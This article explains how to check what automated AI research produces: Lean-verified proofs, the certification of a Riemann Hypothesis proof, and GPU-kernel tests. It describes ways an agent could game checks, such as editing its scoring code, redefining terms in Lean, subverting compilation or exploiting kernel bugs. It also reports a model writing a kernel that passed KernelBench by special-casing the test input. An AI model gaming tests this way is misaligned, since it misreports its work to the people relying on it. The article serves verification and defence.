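# Checking the Results of Automated AI Research: Proofs, Programs and Design Choices

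## What automated machine-learning research produces and what checking it means

In automated machine-learning research, AI systems do research on other AI models. A person sets the goal and supplies the computing time, and an *automated research system* proposes a change to a model or its training, writes the code, runs the experiment and judges the result. Such a system can produce proofs, programs, measurements and recommendations, and someone then has to decide which of them to accept. This decision is harder when there are many results. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, point out that human referees cannot read so many in any reasonable time, and that, according to the release, only about 42% of the main results had formal proofs that a computer could check.

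### The research loop

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to improve the predictions, and the *optimizer* is the rule that computes each step. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. Since a model can do well on its training text by memorising it, researchers rely on the *validation loss*, which they compute on other text. They often give it in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of that text. *Hyperparameters* are training settings fixed before the run, such as the learning rate (how large the steps are) and the batch size (how much text goes into each step). The *seed* is a number that determines the run's random choices, which in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) are the model's starting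 parameters and the order of the training data. Changing only the seed gives a slightly different model with a slightly different loss.

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a research loop that can run overnight on one graphics processor. The AI agent may change anything in the file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training code, but it may not change the file that contains the data preparation and the evaluation. The agent edits the training file, trains for exactly five minutes and reads the validation loss. It keeps the edit if the loss fell; otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. The time limit allows a fair comparison between runs on one machine, whatever the agent has changed, but not between machines, because a faster processor does more training in five minutes.

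Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, ran a slower version of the loop for ten weeks on an image-recognition model, using about 150 training jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours. For each experiment, their agent proposed a single change, wrote down its reasons, submitted one job and compared the score with that of the current champion. If the changed model scored better, it became the new champion and so the *baseline* that later experiments had to beat. Some decisions the agent made on small problems stayed in place when the problem grew.

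Most attempts produce no improvement. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,197 trials on three tasks, of which the system kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed, broke a size or time limit, or fell short of a required accuracy. Later attempts also build on earlier ones. In one task, an agent moved a small language model's attention computation to faster GPU code, and later agents used the time saved to train the model on more text, which raised its benchmark score.

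### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections take it up piece by piece. An agent spends a night on a language model with 50 million parameters and makes a hundred five-minute runs. In the morning it delivers:

- (a) a theorem that its new optimizer converges, meaning that the steps drive the slope of the loss towards zero, under stated conditions;
- (b) a new GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor, which computes the optimizer's step 1.4 times as fast as the old one;
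- (c) a log in which the validation loss drops from 1.000 to 0.990 bits per byte, with one run for the old optimizer and one for the new;
- (d) advice to use the new optimizer in a model 1,000 times larger, with 50 billion parameters;
- (e) a written report, which explains that the optimizer works because it damps the noisiest directions in each step.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three parts of any check. The *claim* is what the author asserts in words. The *artefact* is the formal theorem, program or statistical script that runs. The *verdict* is what the checking tool returns, such as "proof accepted" or "all tests passed". A good tool ensures that the verdict is right about the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim.

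For the theorem, the claim is the sentence "the optimizer converges". The artefact is a version of that sentence in Lean, a proof assistant in which proofs are code and a small trusted program, the proof kernel, checks every step. Suppose the formal version assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem does not cover the model the agent worked on. This mismatch is the claim-to-artefact gap, and Lean cannot close it because its input does not include the English sentence.

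A Lean translation can also preserve a theorem's statement but change its proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true statement that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and gave it a false proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) = 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the written proof was still wrong. Such a substitution is acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether theorem (a) is true, but not to someone who wants to rely on the reasoning in report (e). A second AI checker is a weak remedy because, as Eigner and colleagues note, two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree.

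The artefact-to-verdict gap concerns whether the verdict is true of the artefact. The gap is narrow for a formal proof, because checking the same proof gives the same answer every time, but repeating a training experiment can change its verdict. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports 26 five-minute runs of an autoresearch port on a small Apple computer. Runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, about four times the invented drop of 0.010. The comparison is rough, because the unchanged recipe completed only 20 optimizer steps in five minutes, and longer training on better hardware may well vary less. A larger validation set does not remove the variation between runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports that, for a model of 50 million parameters evaluated on 204,800 validation samples, the seed contributed more uncertainty than the finite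 sample did.

An agent can also widen this gap if it can edit the code that computes its score. Its program could then print a better number without training a better model. This is a simple case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check is meant to measure. To prevent this, Karpathy locks the evaluation file, and Ning and colleagues measure every score outside the code that their agents are allowed to change.

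### Why a comparison has no certificate

A certificate lets a checker confirm a result without repeating the search for it. A formal proof is its own certificate. Theorem (a) covers infinitely many loss functions, but a checker can confirm it without running the optimizer on any of them, because the proof is a finite text in which each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

"The new optimizer is better than the old one" is a general statement too. Write L(A; D, h, N, r) for the validation loss after training with optimizer A on data D, with hyperparameters h, model size N and seed r. The statement then reads

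$$\mathbb{E}_r\,[L(\text{new}; D, h_{\text{new}}, N, r)] \;<\; \mathbb{E}_r\,[L(\text{old}; D, h_{\text{old}}, N, r)]$$

where 𝔼ᵣ is the average over seeds and each optimizer has the hyperparameters that suit it best. The agent's log holds one number for each side. It covers one dataset and one model size. It may also compare a new optimizer that the agent tuned all night with an old one that nobody tuned at all, and since the agent kept the best of many noisy results, the winning score probably flatters the change (the winner's curse). Advice (d) puts in a value of N at which nobody has run either optimizer.

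More runs reduce the uncertainty, but they never prove the result. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) argue in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* that, in the empirical sciences generally, no amount of data formally proves a generalisation from observations without added assumptions, such as a probability model. An agent could prove in Lean that if the seed-to-seed differences are independent and normally distributed, an advantage this large would rarely arise by chance. The proof would be sound, and the only doubt would be whether the differences meet those two conditions.

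Researchers often skip the extra runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of this. The researchers had been comparing single scores for A and B and concluding that B was worse, without testing whether a second run of A would score the same. When they tested this, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points expected for a benchmark of that size. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses a single seed for each configuration and cites the cost of repetition, as do other recent studies it lists. The cost is a real obstacle because checking a training result requires training again.

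### Is checking easier than finding?

Much of the hope for delegating research to AI rests on the idea that a solution is easier to check than to find. For example, to find the two primes that multiply to 8,051, a solver can divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, failing 22 times before reaching 83, which goes in 97 times. A checker only has to multiply 83 by 97. The difference grows enormously with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei bases a "law" about which tasks AI will learn to solve on this asymmetry.

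John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the idea that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that the intuition comes from problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it rests on examples that are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

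Several replies object that the program in this example comes without a supporting proof. In the sense used for NP, verifying means checking a proof that the producer supplies, and the checker may reject anything that comes without one. The puzzle above shows the difference a proof makes. Suppose someone multiplies 83 by 97 and supplies only the result, 8,051, with the claim that it is a product of two primes. Producing the number took one multiplication, but checking the claim requires the whole search for factors. If the factors are supplied too, checking takes one multiplication and a quick test that both are prime. Another reply adds that, formally, checking cannot be harder than finding if the question is fixed and anything can be chosen to count as a proof, because the checker can always rerun the finder's method. This is little help for experiments, where rerunning the method is the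 work one hoped to avoid.

The replies are weaker against Wentworth's other argument, which is about adversaries. He says reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. A checker that must not miss anything has to handle every possible input, including those designed to deceive it. One respondent answers that a correct report of a security hole is easy to confirm, because one can carry out the attack and see that it works. That is true, but another commenter objects that confirming individual faults does not show that none remain. Someone who accepts a GPU kernel needs to know that it is correct on all the inputs it will receive, and the absence of a reported fault is weak evidence of that.

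Wentworth's 2024 follow-up, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the view that checking is generally easy. Its examples are mostly cases in which nobody can write down the property to check. Wentworth cannot state formally which refrigerator best serves his long-term values. Stating exactly what he wants from a large piece of C code written by a contractor would take at least as much work as writing the code. These are claim-to-artefact gaps, and faster checking does not close them. A commenter adds that reviewers, unlike people writing their own code, cannot limit the code to constructions they understand.

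Wentworth is right that there is no general rule, but as his critics point out, whoever commissions the work can often ask for it in a form that is easy to check. This helps a great deal with theorems. In four small scientific problems that Medvedev and colleagues gave to AI agents, such as finding when a cup of coffee cools to 60 °C, Lean checked proofs of up to 428 lines, while the human reviewer read at most 97 lines of assumptions and conclusions. There is no such short certificate for a measured gain. Advice about a larger model takes far more compute to check than to find, because training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text. If the text grows in step with the model, a model 1,000 times larger takes about a million times as much compute to train, and a five-minute run becomes nine and a half years on the same processor.

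The table applies this to the invented delivery; its costs are rough estimates for that case.

| Output | What a computer can check | What the check costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Convergence theorem | Whether the formal statement follows from its assumptions | Usually seconds or minutes of computing, plus a careful human reading of the statement | Whether the formal statement matches the claim, and whether its assumptions hold for a real network |
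| (b) Faster GPU kernel | Whether its results match those of the old kernel on chosen inputs, and how long each takes | Minutes on one processor; far more for a proof that covers all inputs | Inputs that nobody tried, and speed on other hardware |
| (c) Drop in validation loss | Whether the drop reappears with new seeds and on unused data | 100 minutes for ten runs of each optimizer | Whether the old optimizer had equally good tuning, and whether the gain holds on other data |
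| (d) Advice for a model 1,000 times larger | Whether the gain persists across a series of small and medium models | From hours to weeks for the series; about a million times the original run for a direct test | Whether the trend continues up to the full size |
| (e) Written report | Whether its numbers match the logs, its code runs and its references exist | Minutes of computing, then hours of expert reading | Whether the explanation is the true cause of the gain |

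## Checking a machine-written proof

Output (a) of the invented delivery is a theorem that the new optimizer converges. If the agent wrote the proof in Lean, a reader can know that the argument holds without following it, but somebody still has to read the formal statement and find out how the check was run, because "checked in Lean" can mean anything from a file that opened without error messages to a proof that several independent programs accepted. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives tests for such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, lists his tests as whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

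### How Lean reaches a verdict

Mathematicians turned to machines because human referees can't reliably check long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and then said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales began a project in 2003 to check the proof by computer, and finished it in 2014.

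Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Nobody writes at that level by hand, so a large program in Lean called the elaborator translates what the author typed, shortcuts included, into a proof term, which is a long expression in a minimal logical language. The proof kernel then checks this term, which Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe as untrusted in *Lean*. The kernel applies the same rules to every term, whether it came from a professor, a language model or a faulty piece of automation.

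Automatic checking suits AI systems, which may write a thousand wrong proofs for every right one. But a Lean file is also a program that can run arbitrary commands while it compiles. An agent could leave a proof unfinished and use these commands to change what appears on the screen, so opening its file and seeing no errors is a weak check.

### The procedure in order

In June 2026 the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, launched Comparator, a proof checker designed on the assumption that whoever wrote a proof may be trying to cheat. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use it to mark answers to a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The first five steps below follow their account, and the sixth goes beyond it.

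1. Fix the formal statement before the search begins, and keep a copy that the agent cannot edit. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, read each of these against the original. This prevents an agent that fails at the question from quietly choosing an easier one.

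2. Build the submission in isolation. The agent works inside one container, a sealed-off computing environment, and only its Lean source text ever leaves. A second container holds a clean copy of Lean and of Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics. Comparator compiles the submission there in a sandbox that can write to very little, and it computes the verdict outside the sandbox. If the agent has altered its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, the alteration has no effect, and commands that run during compilation cannot reach the verdict.

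3. Compare the statement, and every definition behind it, with the trusted copy. A theorem that merely resembles the conjecture fails. So does an identical sentence with altered definitions. Without this step, an agent could leave "the optimizer converges" untouched and redefine "converges" so that every sequence does.

4. List the axioms, the statements that the proof uses without proving them. Comparator permits Lean's standard three. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, one allows mathematicians to treat related objects as the same object, and one is a form of the axiom of choice. Any axiom that the agent declared for itself fails the test, as does `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The shortcut `native_decide` fails too. It settles a question by running compiled code, so the result depends on the Lean compiler as well as the kernel, and there is a known way to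 subvert it.

5. Replay the whole submission through the proof kernel. One Lean option switches the kernel off, and code that generates other Lean code can insert a theorem into Lean's records without a check. Comparator therefore ignores the agent's own compilation and starts again from nothing.

6. Repeat the check with independent programs. Lean can export a proof as plain data, which proof checkers by other authors, in other programming languages, can then read. This guards against errors in the official kernel.

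After the first five steps, Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. They also have to trust the formal statement, and no later step can correct an error in it. For theorem (a), the recipient needs the agent's complete project as well as the proof file. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a project records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so others can compile the same code.

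The benefit of machine checking is clearest when most attempts fail. With one attempt at each conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247, and four other models resolved none. No expert had to read the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with First Proof, a project in which thirty referees marked 39 AI submissions written in ordinary mathematical prose, with two or three referees for each. Those referees also judged novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, which Comparator does not check.

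### A correct proof of the wrong statement

All functions in Lean must return a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics defines none. Mathlib therefore sets 1/0 = 0. In the natural numbers, which have no negatives, subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions keep formal proofs short and do no harm if whoever writes a statement remembers them.

Suppose two optimizers produce image classifiers that make a and b mistakes on a test. An agent claims that the two counts are equal and writes this in Lean as a − b = 0, with a and b as natural numbers. Lean accepts a proof of this when a = 2 and b = 3, because its subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true difference is negative. The formal statement therefore means only that a is no larger than b.

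Division can do more damage to a theorem like (a). Convergence proofs often end with a bound such as C/T, where C is a positive constant and T is the number of training steps. The bound shrinks as T grows but never reaches zero. Now consider a stronger claim, that some finite number of steps brings the bound below every positive number ε:

$$\exists\, T \in \mathbb{N}\;\; \forall\, \varepsilon > 0:\quad \frac{C}{T} < \varepsilon$$

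This statement is false on paper. If C = 5, then 5,000 steps give 0.001, which is not below 0.0001, and every larger T fails for some smaller ε. In Lean the statement is true and has a one-line proof that takes T = 0, because Lean defines 5/0 as 0, which is below every positive ε. The kernel accepts this proof, which needs no forbidden axiom, and Comparator finds that it matches the trusted statement exactly. The agent could then report that the optimizer reaches a perfectly flat point in finitely many steps, although the proof concerns a run with no steps. Adding the condition T > 0 makes the formal statement false, as it is on paper.

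The same slip can turn a true theorem into a false one. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and a suitable step size η, a textbook result states that after T steps of ordinary gradient descent, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most D²/(2ηT), where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. If the Lean version omits the condition T > 0, it also implies that the loss is at its lowest before training starts. An agent allowed to prove or disprove the statement can refute it with that one case, and a careless reader might conclude that the textbook is wrong.

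A third mismatch is in how the optimizer handles division by zero. In a training program, dividing by zero usually gives infinity or an error value that spoils the rest of the run. In Lean it gives zero, so the formal optimizer leaves the parameters unchanged for that step. The theorem would then describe an algorithm that doesn't fail in this way, unlike the one in the agent's code.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives some evidence of how often formal statements are wrong in practice. It tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which an earlier team had translated into Lean with an AI agent. A checker called SafeVerify credited Claude Opus 4.8 with 147 solutions. On the same submissions, Comparator rejected those for five conjectures whose formalizations had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because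 it ran out of computing resources, which brought the total to 144.

That is a small correction, but it covers only defects that a tool can detect. A well-formed statement that means the wrong thing passes both checkers. Adamczewski thinks some of the 492 are likely wrong in this way, and he notes that a wrong statement is probably easier to resolve than a right one, which would concentrate the errors among the resolved statements. However, the earlier team had people review all 44 conjectures that its own system resolved, and they found no mistranslations. These conjectures are also about whole numbers and simple operations. A theorem about training a network depends on longer chains of definitions, with gradients, probabilities and averages over random data, any of which could be mistranslated.

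Sometimes the English statement of a problem is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom mention Erdős problem 741, in which "density" could have any of several definitions. The earlier team's agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another. It remains open under a third, so simply calling the problem "solved" would obscure these differences.

The best defence against a misstated theorem is to have someone other than the prover write the statement. The next best is to test the statement as one would test a program, by putting in zero steps, a network with one parameter or a constant loss, and checking that it still makes sense. One can also prove easy consequences that ought to follow from the statement, which must be wrong if any of them is absurd.

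### Faults in the proof kernel

A soundness bug is a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can make every statement provable, because a contradiction implies anything. With an accepted proof that 0 = 1, an agent could prove in one line each that its optimizer converges and that it does not. Lean's developers fixed soundness bugs in versions 4.32.1 and 4.34.0. A mathematician working by hand would find such a bug only by accident, but an AI system rewarded for each accepted proof has a reason to look for one and many thousands of attempts to find it.

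In Xena, Buzzard accepts neither the view that a paper with Lean code must be correct nor the view that Lean verification shows little because Lean has had a soundness bug, may have more, and AI systems will exploit them. The second view goes too far largely because Lean proofs can be tested with independent checkers. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. To pass every checker, a false proof would have to exploit a fault they all share. In April 2026 the Lean FRO reported the opening of the Lean Kernel Arena, which publicly compares such checkers.

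Writing checkers independently does not help if the flaw lies in Lean's logic, because every faithful checker would reproduce it. Two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. One must also trust the compiler that builds the checker and the processor that runs it, though running the checker on different machines makes a shared failure less likely.

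A soundness bug is also easier to recover from than a bad experiment. A proof is a fixed text, so anyone who accepted it under an older version of Lean can recheck it with the corrected kernel without having to find the proof again.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026 this procedure was applied to a proof that nobody had read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line.

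Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a paper (Mint, 2026). Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, that serious work began on 6 October, and that the breakthrough came on 15 November. According to the note, a written version would be over 250,000 pages long. Alpöge later called that number a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. Alpöge also said that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

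On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. Their declaration goes through the four tests Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

The statement was the easier part, because Alpöge had not written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal version for Mathlib the year before, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. In ordinary notation it reads:

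$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\;\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\;\; s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one, as it does for 1/0. The definition includes the condition s ≠ 1 so that this arbitrary value cannot affect the result. A reader can check this line in a few minutes, and none of the other 17 million lines can change its meaning. To make sure of that, the community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison function both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement.

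Dozens of people compiled the proof's library and obtained the same exported file. The checkers then worked on this file, which is plain data, so malicious code in the Lean sources could not affect them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. Head Topics reports that the checker nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 modules, although five first hit a limit on computing steps and had to be rerun. Sutherland found no axioms beyond the standard three. He also tested the statement by deriving from the theorem other statements already known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis.

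The joint declaration lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the kernel was still working through the full export in the 22 November update of Sutherland's log. The two accounts may refer to different runs. The discrepancy matters little, since several independent checkers had already accepted the complete proof. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance that something was amiss at "approximately zero".

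Mathematicians have complained less about the proof's correctness than about the lack of human understanding behind it. On the day of the announcement, before the certification, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody could claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that technical validity was displacing clarity and accountability (*AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Radziwiłł, a professor at New York University, said that mathematics is in the end about the question "why?", which the proof does not answer, and that the people left to explain it would get no credit (quoted in OhmyNews, *수학 난제 풀었다는 클로드, 풀이법은 아무도 모른다*). Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand (newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff, *Has the Riemann Hypothesis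 been solved?*).

The Association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. This objection is weak because human reading does not give full certainty either, as the Kepler referees showed. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released a draft of his own proof, which he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, his former thesis adviser, thought it was credible and had no major gaps. OhmyNews reports that readers pointed out flaws within hours, and that the news from Anthropic had forced Masullo to publish before the draft was ready. Although his text is much easier to learn from than Alpöge's, it is much weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true.

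The complaint about understanding is stronger, though how much it matters depends on what the proof is used for. Number theorists have proved many results that begin "if the Riemann Hypothesis holds", and a certificate is enough to remove the "if", but it does not teach them a method for the next problem. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation. However, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a complete account that people can read as of December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, and its president has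 said that the rules date from before AI.

The smaller Erdős results raise the same difficulty. Bloom wrote informal explanations of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra eventually resolved, including three from extra attempts outside the benchmark. He calls these explanations placeholders until experts write proper papers. In one case, the formal theorem is only that a function with a certain property exists, but the argument in the explanation also seems to show how fast that function can grow. Someone who kept only the certificate would lose that information.

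### Manuscripts without a formal proof

OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts give readers much less evidence to rely on. Xena estimates that around 45% came with some Lean code. The lower figure from Eigner and colleagues counts only main results, and a paper may include Lean code for a lemma but not for its main theorem. Roughly 400 manuscripts have no Lean code, so readers depend on ordinary refereeing, with no guarantee that anyone will do it.

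OpenAI has already had to withdraw three of the 400 proofs. None of the three had Lean code, and the cause was a sign error, which a reader can easily miss but a proof kernel would reject at once. Three out of 400 is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the other proofs a competent person has read closely.

The manuscripts with Lean code also need checking, because the code may prove a weaker theorem than the one in the paper or rest on an extra axiom. Buzzard's tests can catch these problems, but he noted on 12 November that in many cases nobody had yet applied them systematically. The Riemann proof had dozens of volunteers and a statement that was already in Mathlib. For an obscure result, somebody must first write the statement and then persuade an expert to read it.

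One response is to formalize everything quickly with AI. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the aim but are deeply concerned about the haste. They think a poor effort is more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Shared definitions could cause such damage. If a library's definition of convergence is subtly wrong, the kernel will still correctly check every theorem that uses it, but none of those theorems will mean what readers think they mean.

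### From theorem (a) to a trained network

Suppose theorem (a) passes every step, so that its statement is sound, its axioms are standard and four checkers accept the proof. The recipient still has to decide how much the theorem counts in favour of the optimizer. The history of Adam is a useful guide to that decision.

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014, and it became one of the most widely used optimizers for neural networks. It keeps a running average v of the squared slopes and divides each step by the square root of v, so that parameters with large slopes do not make huge jumps. If g is the current slope and β sets how long the average remembers, the rule is

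$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)g^2, \qquad \text{step} = -\,\alpha\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where α is the learning rate. Adam also averages the slopes themselves, which the example below leaves out. The original paper offered a proof that on convex losses Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameter value.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) showed that the proof was wrong. One line requires that α/√v never increase, but v can fall after a large slope, which makes α/√v rise. The paper also gave a simple problem on which Adam fails. It has one parameter x between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The three losses add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best choice is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent moves x in the right direction, by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 units in each cycle. Once the pattern has settled, Adam with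 β = 0.1 divides the three slopes by about 2.86, 1.31 and 1.04. Its moves are −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97, a total of +0.68, so it drifts to x = 1, the worst choice.

Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty line in this proof. The error remained for about three years in one of the best-known papers in machine learning. During that time people trained many networks with Adam, and it worked well. It still does, usually in a variant called AdamW. Reddi, Kale and Kumar could construct a bad problem for other fixed values of β too, but they could choose it from all convex losses, so its slopes need not resemble those that occur when a network learns from text.

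The optimizer may therefore work even though its convergence theorem was false. Proving a correct version would still not show that it trains networks faster than the old optimizer, which may well satisfy a similar theorem. Theorem (a) is the claim that the slope of the loss tends towards zero as the number of steps grows without limit, whereas the agent's runs last five minutes. A theorem that includes a rate, such as C/T, gives an upper bound on the slope, and an optimizer with a worse bound can still be faster in practice if its bound is loose. A slope near zero may also mean that training has stalled on a plateau where the loss is still high.

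The recipient should check the assumptions of theorem (a) before its proof. The theorem requires a convex loss, which the agent's network does not have. It may also require a learning rate that shrinks in a particular way, and the recipient can see from the training code whether the agent used one. A theorem is useful when its assumptions hold, because it rules out certain failures, such as a run in which the steps grow without limit. The recipient would still need experiments to decide whether to replace the old optimizer.

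## Checking a program by testing it

Output (b) of the invented delivery is a GPU kernel that computes the optimizer's step 1.4 times as fast as the old one. To check it, the recipient can run both kernels on the same inputs, compare the results and time each one. The old kernel is then the *reference implementation*, the program whose output counts as correct. Unlike a proof, this test covers only the inputs the recipient tried.

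Much of the evidence on how such tests fail comes from KernelBench, a benchmark published in 2025. Its 250 problems range from single operations, such as a matrix product, to whole neural networks. In each problem, an AI model receives code written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and must write GPU code that computes the same thing faster.

Since a program computes the score, researchers can also use it as a reward in training. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model this way. A correct kernel scored 0.3 points plus its speedup over PyTorch, and a wrong one scored zero. Under this rule, a correct kernel that matches PyTorch's speed scores 1.3, while a wrong kernel that passes the test with an apparent 100-fold speedup scores 100.3, about 77 times as much. A model trained on a faulty test can therefore learn to exploit the fault.

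The recipient of kernel (b) should first store the reference and the tests where the agent cannot change them. The recipient should then run the new kernel in a fresh process, before the reference, on varied inputs the agent has not seen. Next, the recipient should compare the outputs using a tolerance that suits their size, and time the kernel against the fastest version available. Finally, the recipient should put the new kernel into the full training run. Each precaution guards against a fault that researchers have found in practice.

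### Varied and hidden inputs

Testers can rarely try every input. A computer running a billion tests a second could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion inputs to a function of one 32-bit number in about four seconds, but it would need about 585 years for a function of two such numbers. Testers therefore rely on samples, and a large sample is no help if its inputs are all of the same kind.

ReLU, an operation common in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. One KernelBench problem applies it to a table of 4,096 by 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had exactly this size and, if so, returned it unchanged. That is the right answer when no number is negative, so KernelBench accepted the kernel and recorded a 374-fold speedup. The test compared about 1.6 billion numbers, but testing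 more numbers from the same range would not have revealed the fault.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report this case in *KernelBench-Verified* and offer a remedy. They run each kernel on the original inputs and then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel must pass all four tests, and the ReLU shortcut fails the one that multiplies the inputs by −1.

The other two tests catch honest mistakes. One kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The algebra is correct, but the method subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers after the computer has rounded them. For 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, the true variance is 0.667, but a machine that kept seven digits would get 1,002,002 − 1,002,001 = 1. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

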